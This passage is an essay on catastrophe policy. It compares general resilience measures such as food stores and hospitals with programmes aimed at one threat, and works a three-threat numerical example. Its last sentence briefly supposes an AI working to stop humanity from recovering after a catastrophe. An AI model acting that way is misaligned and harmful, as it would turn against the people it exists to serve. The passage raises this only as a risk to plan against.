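When nobody can rank the threats reliably, governments can look for measures that help with several of them. Food stores would help after a nuclear war, a supereruption or an asteroid impact, and stronger hospitals would help in both natural and engineered pandemics. Willis and colleagues favour resilient communities partly because people with different ethical views can support them. Resilience would also help in ordinary disasters, so even people who care little about extinction would benefit from the spending.

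Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reach a similar position on AI. They expect AI to transform society, though at a pace set by people and institutions. They want a broad set of defences, and making AI systems behave as intended is only one of them. They write that resilience is the most neglected part and must become central, and their argument doesn't depend on an agreed probability of extinction.

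Whether general measures beat targeted ones depends on how well people can choose which threat to target. In a hypothetical case with three threats, one carries a 5% risk and the other two carry 0.5% each. A targeted programme would halve one of these risks, while a general programme would cut all three by a quarter.

| Programme | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|
| Targeted at the largest threat | 2.5 points |
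| Targeted at one of the others | 0.25 points |
| General | 1.5 points |

Choosing a target at random would remove 1 point on average, less than the general programme. The targeted programme becomes the better choice once the chance of picking the largest threat is above about 56%. A tenfold gap with one order of magnitude of uncertainty gives a 76% chance, which would be enough in this example. If general preparation cut each threat by only a tenth, targeting would be better even if the target were chosen at random.

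Resilience also protects better against some of these threats than others. Food stores and backup power supplies help survivors, so they do more to keep a catastrophe from leading to extinction than to prevent the catastrophe. They could help a great deal after a nuclear war, which would probably leave many people alive, but would do little against an AI working to stop people from recovering.
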